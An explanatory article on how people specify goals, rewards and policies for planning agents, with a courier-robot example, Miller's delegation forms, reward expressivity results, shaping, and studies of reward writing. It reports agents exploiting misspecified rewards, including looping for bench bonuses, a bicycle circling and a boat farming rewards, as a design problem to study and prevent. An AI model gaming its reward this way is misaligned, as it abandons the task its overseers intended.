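# Human oversight of planning agents specified through goals, reward functions and policies

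## What a planning agent is and where a supervisor acts on it

A planning agent is a system that works out its own sequence of actions from a model of the world and a stated objective. Examples include a warehouse robot that finds its own way to a dock when ordered to bring a container there, and a program that books a trip by sending requests to several websites. Ghallab, Nau and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a textbook on the subject, count both robots and web-based service agents as "acting systems". The person in charge of such a system states what should happen, what each outcome is worth and what the agent must avoid, rather than choosing its movements. Software called the planner turns these statements into behaviour.

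The specification is everything people state to direct a planning agent: goals, rewards, limits, priorities and rules in ordinary language. A designer writes it before the system is used, and an operator works with the system during use. Both are called supervisors here. Computer scientists have an exact account of what a planner does with a specification. The account of the human side comes from human factors, the engineering field that studies how people and equipment work together, and it is older and much less exact.

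### States, actions and plans

A planner's model is built from states, each of which describes everything relevant at one moment. *Deterministic Representation and Acting* (Nau, 2025), a set of lecture slides for the same textbook, uses the example of a small yard with one robot, two containers and three loading docks. Four facts define the state: where the robot is, what it carries, and where each container is. These facts can be combined in 144 ways, but only 45 are physically possible. The rest include combinations in which a container sits on a robot that carries nothing.

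An action moves the world from one state to another, and that move is a transition. Classical planning, the simplest standard form of the problem, describes each action by its preconditions and its effects. To take a container, the robot must be empty and must stand at the same dock as the container; afterwards the container is on the robot. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, write the general rule in one line. If the preconditions of action a hold in state s, the next state is

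(s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

In words: strike out the facts that the action deletes, put in the facts that it adds, and keep everything else as it was.

The objective in classical planning is a goal, a set of facts that must hold at the end and that describe only part of the world. Suppose a robot is at dock 2 carrying container 1, and the goal is "container 1 at dock 1". A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to one that satisfies the goal, such as moving to dock 1 and putting the container down. Two three-step sequences also satisfy the goal, because the robot can then drive on to dock 2 or dock 3. The goal doesn't rule out this extra drive. Planners usually leave it out only because they look for the shortest or lowest-cost plan.

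The model assumes a finite world that changes only when the agent acts, full knowledge of the current state, and actions that always have their stated effects. Nau points out that most real environments violate these assumptions, and that this is tolerable as long as the resulting errors are rare and mild. For example, a gripper may slip on a doorknob, a door may be locked, or somebody may put an extra object on the robot. The model also leaves out some details on purpose. In one of Nau's examples, a service robot follows a five-action plan to fetch an object from another room, and the action that takes it into the hall ignores the door it has to open on the way.

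Deliberate omissions are the more awkward kind for a supervisor. If the model has no fact for the state of the carpet, no goal can refer to the carpet, and every plan will appear to leave it untouched. In *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, Sheridan (1984) notes that the operator and the computer each have a model of the process, and distinguishes how definite a model is ("knowledge") from how well it agrees with the other model or with the truth ("calibration"). Sheridan's measures of miscalibration go to infinity when a model gives zero probability to something that could occur. This is reasonable, because no later evidence can then shift the model. Much the same applies to something the model omits altogether.

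### Rewards and policies

Classical planning does not model chance, and a plan either reaches the goal or fails. A Markov decision process (MDP) allows for both chance and degrees of success. It consists of states, actions, a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action, a discount factor, and a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or action. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

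*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the standard textbook on agents that learn from reward, gives the example of a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The robot's model has two states, battery high and battery low. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, go home to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. Searching on a low battery may drain it completely, in which case someone has to rescue and recharge the robot, and the reward is −3.

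Suppose a search leaves the battery level unchanged nine times in ten, waiting brings in half a can on average, and the discount factor is 0.9. If a search brings in one can on average, an agent with a low battery does best to go home and recharge. If a search brings in three, it does best to keep searching, even though one such search in ten ends in a rescue. The designer's −3 for a rescue is the same in both cases, but in the second the extra cans outweigh the risk of incurring it.

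The quantity that the agent maximises is the expected total of discounted rewards. For one run the total is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and γ the discount factor, between 0 and 1. "Expected" means averaged over everything that chance might do. At γ = 0.9 a reward that arrives on the tenth step counts for about 0.39 of its face value. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts. Tasks that come to a definite end can do without discounting (γ = 1), and then the total is a plain sum.

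The solution to an MDP is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state. Sutton and Barto's definition also lets the rule assign probabilities to several actions. A plan, by contrast, is a fixed list of actions made for one starting point. If somebody lifts the container off the robot halfway, the next action on the list may no longer be possible, and the system has to detect this and plan again. A policy already contains an action for the new state, provided the model contains that state. Policies are harder to read, though: the plan for the loading docks has two lines that anyone can read, while a policy for the same yard has 45 entries, and one for a real building has far more than a person could go through.

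Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis is that one can think of whatever people mean by goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, received over time. They advise designers to use the reward to convey what they want achieved, not how to achieve it. For example, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might find ways to capture them but lose the game.

The two problem forms are closely related. Rani and colleagues turn a goal into a reward function by adding an "exit" action that ends the task and giving a fixed reward for each goal fact that holds at the moment of exit. Discounting then favours reaching the goal quickly. This works for a goal of one fact, but if the goal has two, an agent that starts with one already true can collect half the reward by exiting at once. At a discount factor of 0.9, that is the better choice whenever the other fact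 would take seven or more steps to bring about, since 0.9⁷ is less than one half. Rani and colleagues meant to reward only states that satisfy the whole goal, but their formula adds up rewards fact by fact. Giving the reward only if every fact holds fixes the problem. The example still shows a difficulty with objectives, which is that a formula can look right and one has to work through a case to find the behaviour it produces.

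### Three meanings of "policy"

Writers on supervision also use "policy" for two things that people write themselves. In *Delegation Architectures*, a paper on commanding unmanned military vehicles, Miller uses it for a supervisor's general statement, made in advance, of how good or bad various outcomes would be relative to one another. In one of Miller's systems, a commander states these values and a controller allocates battlefield radio bandwidth accordingly. "Priority statement" is a clearer name for this. Organisations use "policy" for written rules, which are standing instructions in ordinary language, such as a ban on entering a customer's house.

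A planner takes priority statements and written rules as input and produces the policy that solves an MDP. Because both the input and the output can be called "policy", "the supervisor changed the policy" can mean that a person edited one line of instructions or that the agent will now act differently in thousands of states, and the first may well cause the second. It is safest to use "policy" without a qualifier only for the rule that maps states to actions.

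### From picking actions to supervising

Under direct control, a person picks the actions. The operator looks at the screen, moves the stick and looks again, which Miller describes as fine-grained control with tight, fast loops. This gets difficult when the operator is busy with something else or has several vehicles to run. Miller's alternative is delegation, in any of five forms that range from handing over a goal to stating priorities. The supervisor sets the agenda, broadly or in detail, and leaves the machine some authority over how to carry it out. Miller models delegation on ordinary management and adopts the same conditions. The supervisor remains responsible for the outcome, has to know what the machine cannot do, and needs to share with it a common language for tasks, goals and constraints.

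Engineers had worked out much of this two decades earlier under the name of supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop held for the US National Research Council, compares the operator to a manager whose staff turn general directives into detailed actions and send summaries back up. In the strict sense of the term, the computer closes the control loop itself, taking in new information and acting on it with only blanket authorisation from the person. The simplest case in the report is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that stops the doors from closing. In larger systems, one computer interacts with the human and any number of computers below it handle the task, so one supervisor can run many machines.

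This reach puts the supervisor at a distance from the system, since everything they see or do passes through the computer. Sheridan and Hennessy note that no one in this position can be aware of all the events in the system at once, and that the supervisor may not know whether the computer is responding to events or following its instructions regardless of them. The job also changes from continuous work with hand and eye to intermittent mental work.

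Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into five stages. In planning, the supervisor decides what to ask of the machine, including any intermediate aims. In teaching, which Sheridan and Hennessy call instructing, the supervisor puts those decisions into a form the computer can execute. In monitoring, the supervisor watches the automatic operation and makes small adjustments. In intervening, the supervisor stops a task, starts another or takes over by hand. In learning, the supervisor draws on the experience to plan the next run. The stages feed back into one another at intervals that are very short within monitoring, longer between intervening and teaching, and longest between learning and planning.

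The number five is a convention. Sheridan also gave a list of six in 1984, which made discovering that the machine has failed or finished a separate step. Sheridan's short essay in *Automation* has a different six, with "programming" in place of teaching and "diagnosing" added before intervening. These lists divide the same job differently. The word "plan" is more likely to cause confusion, because in Sheridan's scheme it names something the person does. With a planning agent, both the person and the agent plan, and the person plans first.

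*The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026), a study of supervising coding agents, summarizes Sheridan's scheme, in which planning and teaching take place before the system runs, and monitoring and intervening while it runs. A specification moves decisions into the two early stages. Someone driving a robot by joystick can decide what to do about a puddle when it appears, but someone who specifies an objective has to decide beforehand how much it matters if the robot gets wet. Otherwise, the planner's choice will depend on whatever numbers it has. Monitoring also changes, because an operator who asked only for a delivery has no intended path to compare with the robot's, as one who laid out every waypoint would. A strange movement may be a fault or an efficient route that nobody had thought of.

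### The courier robot

For example, a courier robot has to carry a parcel from a gate to a front door. Its designer gives it a reward of +20 for the delivery and −1 for every step, with no discounting. The robot has two possible routes: Route A takes 4 steps and crosses a flower bed, while Route B takes 8 steps and goes around it.

| Route | Steps | Crosses the flower bed | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
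| A | 4 | yes | 20 − 4 = 16 |
| B | 8 | no | 20 − 8 = 12 |

The robot crosses the flower bed because that route is four steps shorter and the reward function has no penalty for damaging the flowers. The robot has not malfunctioned, and the planner's arithmetic is correct. The designer presumably included the −1 per step to keep the robot from dawdling, without thinking of shortcuts.

Adjusting the existing numbers in the reward function does not help much. Raising the delivery reward to 200 makes the totals 196 and 192, and the robot still takes route A. Removing the penalty per step makes both routes worth 20, so the planner may choose either, or a much longer route. Replacing the reward function with the classical goal "parcel at the front door" also leads to route A, because it is the shortest plan. A person steering by joystick would have gone round the flower bed without having to state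 that flowers matter.

Rani and colleagues call an objective misspecified for a desired behaviour if that behaviour is not among the best solutions. They call it underspecified if the desired behaviour is among the best solutions but other behaviours are equally good. If route B is the desired behaviour, the courier's original reward function is misspecified because it favours the wrong route. Removing the step charge makes it underspecified. In conversation, most people would call the original function underspecified too, since it leaves something out.

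Rani and colleagues also separate two tasks that a supervisor faces. The specification problem is to find an objective under which a given behaviour is optimal. The prediction problem is to tell whether a particular behaviour would be optimal under a given objective. For the courier, prediction means foreseeing trampled flowers from the values +20 and −1. To do that, the supervisor also needs to know the layout of the garden and the length of each route, and has to think of comparing the routes. An operator who foresees nothing and relies on monitoring has at most four steps in which to notice where the robot is heading and stop it. That may be enough for a robot in a garden. But most planning agents work with many more states and with objectives that have many more than two terms, so it is much less obvious what a person can still see, predict and correct when setting objectives instead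 of actions.

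## Choosing the form of instruction: goals, plans, limits or priorities

The courier robot crosses the flower bed whether its designer gives it the reward function or the goal "parcel at the front door". A goal is one of five forms of delegation that Miller lists. The others are a full or partial plan to follow, things to avoid (called "limits" here), things to include (which Miller calls "stipulations"), and a priority statement. Each form requires the planner to do something different.

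| Form | Instruction to the courier | What the planner must do | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Parcel at the front door" | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it cannot | The route and all side effects |
| Plan | "Take the eight-step path round the flower bed, then put the parcel down" | Follow the plan whatever comes of it, or report that it cannot | Nothing in a full plan, the missing steps in a partial one |
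| Limit | "Keep out of the flower bed" | Avoid it, or report that it cannot | Everything else, including whether to deliver |
| Stipulation | "Pass the bench on the path" | Include it, or report that it cannot | The way to the bench and the way on from it |
| Priority statement | "Delivery is worth 20, each step costs 1, crossing the flower bed costs 10" | Get the highest value it can | The actions, and any outcome without a number |

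Few of these forms are much use alone. A robot can obey the limit by never leaving the gate. A robot that passes the bench can still cut through the flowers afterwards. A robot following the plan drives the rest of the route even if the parcel falls off at the first corner, and has something to report only when it tries to put the parcel down. Miller treats the forms as building blocks, and for the courier a goal plus a limit is enough to produce the eight-step route.

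The priority statement also sends the robot round the flower bed, since crossing it now yields 20 − 4 − 10 = 6 and going round still yields 12. But if building work lengthens the way round to 15 steps, the value of that route drops to 5 and the robot drives over the flowers. Under the goal and the limit, it would have made the long trip. Unlike a limit, a priority statement allows a long enough detour to outweigh damage to the flower bed, so the designer has to decide whether any number of extra steps would justify that damage.

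The priority statement is also the only form for which Miller lists no duty to report failure. Some option always has the highest value, even when all the options are bad, so the planner never has to report that it cannot comply. A supervisor who wants to know when all the options are bad has to ask for that separately.

### Playbook: plans and stipulations

Miller's Playbook is a mission planner modelled on the book of set moves that a sports team shares. Miller (2014) explains the idea in *Trust and Delegation* with the "Hail Mary" pass in American football, in which many players run far down the field and the quarterback throws to one of them. The name stands for a goal and a restricted range of methods. The players can vary their paths endlessly, but a running play doesn't count as a Hail Mary, even if it gains as much ground. A play therefore restricts the choice of methods more than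 a goal does, but less than a full plan.

The prototype plans missions for teams of unmanned combat aircraft. Its core is a shared task model, which breaks each type of mission into progressively smaller tasks, down to behaviours that the aircraft's control software can carry out. The operator's menus and the planner both use this model, so an instruction refers to the same task in both.

The operator first chooses one of three plays, for example "Airfield Denial". The task model already contains the usual phases of flying in, attacking and flying out. The operator then marks the target, home base, staging point and rendezvous point on a map as stipulations, and may also pick the aircraft or leave that to the planner. The operator can then press "Finish Plan" and let the planner fill in the rest, or specify further details, such as whether the aircraft fly in together or dispersed. The menus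 list only options that are feasible at that moment. In extreme cases, five selections are enough for a workable plan for several aircraft.

If no plan fits the instructions, for example because the operator has chosen targets beyond the range of the aircraft's fuel, the planner reports this. The report is valuable because it arrives before take-off, but it covers only conflicts that the model can represent. A plan that passes the check may still be poor.

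This prototype handles plans and stipulations but not goals or limits. An operator can order an airfield-denial mission but cannot specify the airfield's destruction as a goal, because the task model stores tasks and leaves their purposes implicit. Miller expected that adding goals would require changing the task model, and that adding limits such as "do not fly through this valley" would take less work.

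### Sharing out bandwidth by priority

Miller's other system handles requests for information that field units send over a battlefield network. The network cannot serve every request and no commander can approve each one, so the commander writes priority statements in advance. Each statement assigns a value to a kind of request, described by who is asking, where the information comes from, where it is going and what it contains. In one of Miller's examples, any request for weather information gets 0.2. In another, weather information that a reconnaissance task requests from a particular satellite for a particular division gets 0.8.

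When a request comes in, the software goes down the list and applies the first statement that matches. A controller then uses the resulting values to allocate bandwidth. If the general statement about weather comes first, the reconnaissance request gets 0.2 and the special statement never takes effect. Overlapping statements therefore usually go from the most specific to the least specific.

Miller also lets units describe how fresh, reliable or detailed the information should be. The controller then treats the request's value as a maximum and counts part of it if the request is partly satisfied. The system also combines the priorities set by commanders of different ranks. In one example, a commander values a request at 0.9. The next commander up values it at 0.5 and has set the system to use the superior's figure, so the value becomes 0.5. The commander above that values it at 0.7 and has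 set the system to average the two figures, which gives 0.6. The first commander cannot foresee this result without knowing what both superiors wrote.

Both systems were proofs of concept, showing that software can accept these forms of instruction. Miller had not yet run rigorous trials with human operators, so the systems do not establish whether these forms help people command better.

### What goals and rewards can express

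Some behaviour cannot be specified in certain forms, however carefully the supervisor writes. A goal, for example, can refer to past events only if they affect the final state. If the courier's model records only the positions of the robot and the parcel, both routes end in the same state, so no goal will make a classical planner take the longer one. If the model also records whether the flowers are intact, the goal "parcel at the front door and flowers intact" will make the planner take the longer route.

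Rani and colleagues prove that, for any behaviour that follows the model's transitions and never visits the same state twice, some reward function makes it optimal even if no goal does. Their proof uses a reward function that is zero everywhere. Every policy then earns zero, so every policy is optimal, including taking the detour round the flowers, driving across them and staying at the gate. This reward function is underspecified by Rani and colleagues' own definition. The comparison with goals is also slightly unfair. Every plan satisfies an empty goal, but the classical planner breaks the tie by choosing the shortest plan, which is to do nothing, while the zero reward leaves all policies tied.

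*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives a stronger result. Suppose a designer marks one or more actions as right in each state, then assigns a reward of 0 to those actions and −1 to all others. The optimal policies are then exactly those that always choose right actions. For the courier, each step along the path round the bed gets 0 and any other action gets −1, so the detour is the only optimal route from the gate.

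Rani and colleagues' rewards are sums over single facts, and the recipe doesn't always fit that format. For example, if waiting is right when either of two facts holds alone but wrong when both hold, the two separate rewards of 0 add up to 0 where the recipe needs −1. The recipe also has a practical limitation. Someone who can mark the right action in every state has already worked out the policy, so the reward function only restates it indirectly.

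Even this recipe has limits, because it evaluates each state separately. The rewards so far are all Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three ways to define a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of whole sequences of states and actions. For each definition, they found tasks that no Markov reward captures.

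Some requirements cannot be expressed as a Markov reward function. For example, a designer may want a robot on a grid to always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Four policies are acceptable: always left, always right, always up and always down. If a reward function makes all four optimal, then left and up are both best choices in every square. A robot that goes left in one square and up in the next is then also optimal, which the designer wanted to rule out. For the same reason, a Markov reward cannot express a requirement to use each of two actions in exactly one of two places. Nor can it make random behaviour the only optimum. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* gives the example of playing rock, paper and scissors equally often. A designer who wants a patrol robot to be unpredictable would face this problem.

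These could be contrived exceptions, so Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some of the sets had no matching reward function, and the share with one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The tasks people want are not random sets, so the exact shares mean little for practice. But given the trend, a request of the form "do it this way or that quite different way, but don't mix them" is likely to be hard to express as a reward function.

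A designer can test for this with an algorithm from Abel and colleagues, which takes an environment and a task and either returns a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm calculates how often each policy visits each state, does the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one by a single action, and looks for rewards that make the acceptable policies equally good and the others worse. Its running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem. However, the designer has to supply a full description of the environment and the list of acceptable policies, and most supervisors don't have both.

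Another of their theorems matters more to anyone who writes one specification for many sites. It shows that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single reward function that works in all of them. The designer therefore needs to know where the agent will operate.

### Adding memory

A robot that must keep to one direction needs to remember its first move, and a reward machine supplies this memory. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines a reward machine as a small set of internal states with rules for moving between them when certain events occur. The reward at each step depends on both the reward machine's state and the state of the world.

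In the main example, a robot has to bring coffee to an office without breaking any decorations. The reward machine starts in a state that gives no reward. When the robot picks up coffee, the machine moves to a second state, in which reaching the office gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. Stepping on a decoration in either state ends the task with no reward. The reward for being in the office therefore depends on whether the robot picked up coffee first, which a Markov reward over the robot's position alone could not express.

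For the robot on the grid, a machine with five states is enough, one for the start and one for each direction. The first move selects the direction, and every later move in a different direction incurs a penalty of 1. The planner does not have to change, because the pair of world state and machine state serves as the state of an ordinary MDP.

Reward machines have finitely many states, so they cannot keep an unlimited count, such as the number of times a robot has visited a room. They also depend on what Toro Icarte and colleagues call a labelling function, which detects the events the machines respond to. If nobody has written a detector for flower beds, the machine cannot react to them.

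Another remedy is to use a reward with several components. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) proves that such rewards can characterise every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies.

The theory is unsettled. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare ways of stating objectives to languages. Each has a form (the numbers or formulas) and a meaning (the ranking of behaviours it produces). A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank behaviours the same way. Abel and Ho also restate a theorem that Bowling and colleagues proved in 2023. It shows that a Markov reward can represent someone's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility and a fifth about how a delay changes their strength.

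A strict ranking such as "no number of deliveries justifies any risk to a person" violates continuity, one of the standard axioms, which requires that a large enough gain can outweigh a small enough risk. In a single finite environment, a large enough penalty will produce the same behaviour as the strict ranking, but how large it must be depends on the environment, which is a reason to state a limit directly rather than as a penalty. In Abel and Ho's comparison of goal languages, both constraints and strict rankings can express more than a Markov reward, but only constraints keep the efficient step-by-step computation that makes Markov rewards convenient. They leave open which axioms a theory of goals should adopt, and whether it should start from rewards or from preferences.

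### A procedure for choosing

The expressive power of a form determines which requests people can write in it, but not how well they write them. If the request depends on what the agent did earlier, the supervisor needs a plan, a reward machine or a model that records the relevant history. Otherwise the choice depends mostly on the time available, how foreseeable the situations are, and how much the supervisor trusts the planner's model.

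The first consideration is how far ahead the instruction is given. A supervisor who gives an order for one job, just before it starts, usually knows the situation and can name a goal or a plan. Miller recommends priority statements for orders issued well in advance, and for supervisors who have no single end state in mind. More specific instructions generally bring the result closer to what the supervisor wants, but they take longer to give. Miller notes in *Trust and Delegation* that calling a play takes very little time, adding detail takes more, and reviewing the planner's proposal takes more still, though the supervisor then understands better what will happen.

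The next step is to list the situations the agent may meet. A limit or a plan can deal with each one the supervisor can foresee. The wording should also work in other places. In the courier's garden, "keep out of flower beds" and "take the eight-step path" produce the same route, but only the limit is useful next door. Priorities can deal with conflicts that nobody can list beforehand, but they work only for outcomes that have a numerical value.

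Human subordinates fill the remaining gaps in their instructions with shared conventions, which Miller calls the "backplane". For example, a captain doesn't have to tell a football team not to shoot its opponents. A planner has such conventions only if somebody has built them in. One is the default that sends an unmanned aircraft back to a set point when it loses its control signal.

The choice should also depend on how far the operator can trust the planner's model. *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) contrasts "Get me to LAX on Monday" with an order that also names the booking site, asks for a non-stop flight if possible and adds a car and a hotel. The short order suits a subordinate who knows how to arrange travel. An operator can likewise tell an unmanned aircraft to fly over a target and photograph it, or can send it from waypoint to waypoint.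 The waypoints are safer if the planner's map is out of date or leaves out something important.

The answers can conflict. An order given months ahead for unfamiliar places calls for priorities, while a poor model calls for detailed instructions that nobody can write yet. The supervisor can then hold back some authority. Miller describes seven levels of authority. With full authority, the planner acts without reporting. At the "override" level, it goes ahead unless the supervisor steps in, and at the "approval" level, it submits a plan and waits. The level can differ between parts of one task, so the courier might use paved paths freely but need approval for any route across open ground. Someone must then be available when the request arrives, which takes some of the time delegation was meant to save.

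## Writing a goal or reward function

To write a reward function, the designer lists the outcomes that matter, sets the trade-offs between them, computes the best policy, compares it with the intended behaviour, and revises the function. Writing a goal takes the same steps except for setting trade-offs, since a fact is either in the goal or not. *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches* (Taylor, 2023) describes this as joint work between subject experts, who know the task, and engineers, who turn that knowledge into a model. In the courier's case, the householder knows about the flowers and the designer knows how a planner responds to a reward of −1 per step.

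### From outcomes to numbers

The list of outcomes is often longer than it first seems. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists eight for a self-driving car: progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on the world outside. Figures that regulators collect, such as miles per collision, cover only two of these. For the courier, the delivery, the time it takes and the state of the flowers are enough.

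Suppose the designer sets a penalty of p for crossing the flower bed. Route A, across the flowers, is worth 16 − p, and route B, around them, is still worth 12. The robot goes around if p is above 4. If p is exactly 4, the routes tie and the reward function is underspecified. The threshold equals the reward lost by taking the four extra steps, so it changes with the garden. If the route around the flowers took 15 steps, the threshold would be 11.

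A designer who adjusts the penalty for crossing the flowers until the robot behaves may stop at 5, which works in this garden but may fail in the next. It is better to ask the householder how many extra steps it is worth taking to save the flowers. If the answer is 30, the penalty is 30 wherever the robot works. But the penalty also determines whether the robot delivers at all when it can't avoid the flowers. In a garden where the only route takes four steps across them, a delivery yields 20 − 4 − 30 = −14, so a robot that gets 0 for waiting at the gate will stay there. If the householder would rather lose the flowers than the parcel, the reward for delivery has to be more than 34.

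For a model of this size, a computer can find the best policy exactly. One standard method, value iteration, recalculates the highest total reward obtainable from each state until the values stop changing. The designer then runs the policy and looks for unwanted behaviour, which is easier with a list written beforehand. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), 14 robotics experts wrote reward functions for simulated driving. The researchers had no true reward function to compare these with, so they counted violations of seven criteria, including collisions, leaving the track and stopping.

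### Bonuses for progress

Many reward functions contain terms that the designer doesn't value for their own sake. A delivery agent that learns by trial and error may wander for a long time before it delivers its first parcel, and until then the delivery reward gives it no guidance. Designers therefore add rewards for signs of progress, a practice called reward shaping.

Suppose the courier has its original reward function, with no penalty for crossing the flowers, and a bench stands one step from the gate on the path around the flower bed. To draw the robot onto the path, the designer adds +3 for each touch of the bench. A lap from the gate to the bench and back takes two steps, so it earns 3 − 2 = 1. In a 100-step shift that ends early if the parcel is delivered, the best plan is to do laps for 96 steps and then deliver in the last four by crossing the flowers. This plan earns 48 + 16 =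 64, while going straight to the door earns at most 16.

Changing the size of the bonus does not help, because it must exceed 4 for the path to score higher than the flower bed on a single trip, but laps yield a net gain once it exceeds 2. Real learning agents have found similar loops. Taylor mentions a simulated bicycle that rode in circles and a boat that kept collecting rewards instead of completing its task. DeepMind (2020) attributes such behaviour to a misspecified task rather than to a flaw in the learning algorithm.

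Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known bugs in shaping to bonuses that do not come from a "potential". A potential is a number Φ(s) that the designer assigns to each state s. For each step from a state s to a state s′, potential-based shaping adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the ordinary reward, where γ is the discount factor. Give the bench a potential of 3 and every other place a potential of 0. Without discounting, the robot gets +3 for reaching the bench and −3 for leaving it, so a lap yields 3 − 3 − 2 = −2 and the loop no longer pays. With a discount factor of 0.9, reaching the bench earns 2.7. Leaving it costs 3, which counts as 2.7 because it comes one step later.

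Over a whole run, nearly all the potentials cancel, because the formula adds each one on arrival and subtracts it on departure. Only the starting state's potential remains, and the formula subtracts it equally from every total, as *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) shows for an endless run. Shaping therefore preserves the best policy and the ranking of all behaviours that start from the same state. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates. If a designer can assume nothing about the transitions or the original rewards, no other kind of per-step bonus is guaranteed to preserve the best policy, apart from rescaling the whole reward.

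The guarantee covers whole runs, not single steps. If the gate had a potential of −10, a robot standing still there with a discount factor of 0.9 would receive −9 + 10 = +1 at every step. Over an endless run, these bonuses add up to 10 after discounting, the same total that every other policy starting at the gate receives. A designer who saw only the +1 at each step in the log might mistake it for a loophole.

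Runs that end need one more precaution. After H steps, according to the formula in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024), shaping has changed the total by

γᴴΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

The state in which a run ends depends on what the robot did. A robot at the bench when the shift ends would keep 3 points that a robot at the front door would not, and with larger potentials this could change the best plan. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the potential must be zero wherever the run ends, because no step remains on which to take it back.

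Shaping of this kind will not move the robot onto the path either. The robot still crosses the flowers for a total of 16, because shaping preserves whichever policy is best under the reward function, even if that policy is a bad one. Keeping the robot off the flowers requires a penalty in the reward function itself. The bench's potential can only help the robot learn faster.

### What people without AI training write

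Rani and colleagues tested how well ordinary people write goals and reward functions. They recruited 15 people online, ten of whom had never taken an AI course, and used three small simulated domains: a robot moving a suitcase, blocks to be stacked, and a self-driving car that had to carry a passenger and charge its battery. Each domain had six or seven facts and four or five actions. Participants watched a video of a behaviour and specified it in two ways. They wrote a goal by listing the facts to achieve, and a reward function by scoring pairs of facts and actions in a table, such as 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase.

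The study produced 45 goals and 45 reward functions. Rani and colleagues compared the goals with the correct list of facts, and used value iteration to check whether each reward function led to the behaviour in the video. They had expected people to do better with goals than with reward functions.

| Study | People | Correct goals | Correct reward functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main study, three domains | 15 | 18% | 47% |
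| Follow-up with videos that showed facts becoming false | 5 | 73% | 67% |
| Follow-up with scores for facts only, one domain | 15 | 67% | 67% |

The 47% figure for correct reward functions in the main study includes 9 percentage points for underspecified ones. A goal that left out a necessary fact, however, counted as wrong. Without the underspecified reward functions, the figure is 38%, still about twice that for goals. Most of the other correct reward functions contained more scores than they needed.

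The most common mistake in the goals was listing intermediate facts. For example, participants included "the robot is holding the suitcase" although the robot puts the suitcase down at the end of the video. No state satisfies both that fact and the suitcase's final position, so no plan exists. Participants had summarised the procedure instead of describing the final state, as a goal must. The courier's designer would make the same mistake by adding "robot carries the parcel" to "parcel at the front door", though a planner can at least report that this goal is impossible.

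In a reward function, a score for holding the suitcase often does no harm, because the robot can collect it on the way. But this score is a bonus for progress, like the +3 for touching the bench. The study could not show the damage such bonuses may do because, as Rani and colleagues note, the agents in their scenarios could not get stuck in loops.

The first follow-up added animations to the videos to mark which facts became false. Participants then did as well with goals as with rewards, which suggests that many had missed the change before, though five people is a very small sample. The second follow-up removed actions from the scoring table and used only the suitcase task. Rani and colleagues conclude from the equal results that the actions had helped people write rewards in the main study. The figures support this only weakly, because reward functions were correct more often without the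 actions than with them. The choice of task or participants could explain the improvement in both columns.

Participants found reward functions harder to specify than goals. In the main study, they took an average of 149 seconds to specify a reward function and 82 seconds to specify a goal. They rated mental demand at 12.7 out of 20 for rewards and 9.4 for goals, and 87% found goals easier to specify. They also rated their own performance at 14.2 for goals and 10.2 for rewards. High scores probably mean success, in which case participants felt more successful with goals even though they made more mistakes with them. Designers should therefore not choose goals merely because the people writing them feel at ease with them.

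The tasks were small enough for participants to list every fact, and they involved no chance events. Participants also had a video of the behaviour to reproduce, whereas a designer normally has to decide which outcomes matter. The courier's designer got that decision wrong.

### Trial and error by experts

Writing a reward function is difficult even for people with expertise. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, an hour to train an agent in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner and water in another. Over 200 steps, the agent scores a point for each step on which it is not hungry. It gets hungry again whenever it stops eating, cannot eat while thirsty, and has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Participants chose a learning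 algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

A correct reward function could simply give 1 for every step on which the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise, and any of the algorithms on offer could learn from it. Yet 97% of participants added shaping, and 53% submitted a reward function whose best policy failed in at least one layout of the grid. 83% of the reward functions were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% were when they were in opposite corners.

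Booth and colleagues found the main cause in the way participants thought about rewards. Most of them (83%) judged how good each state was and assigned numbers accordingly. One participant chose these:

| State | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 |

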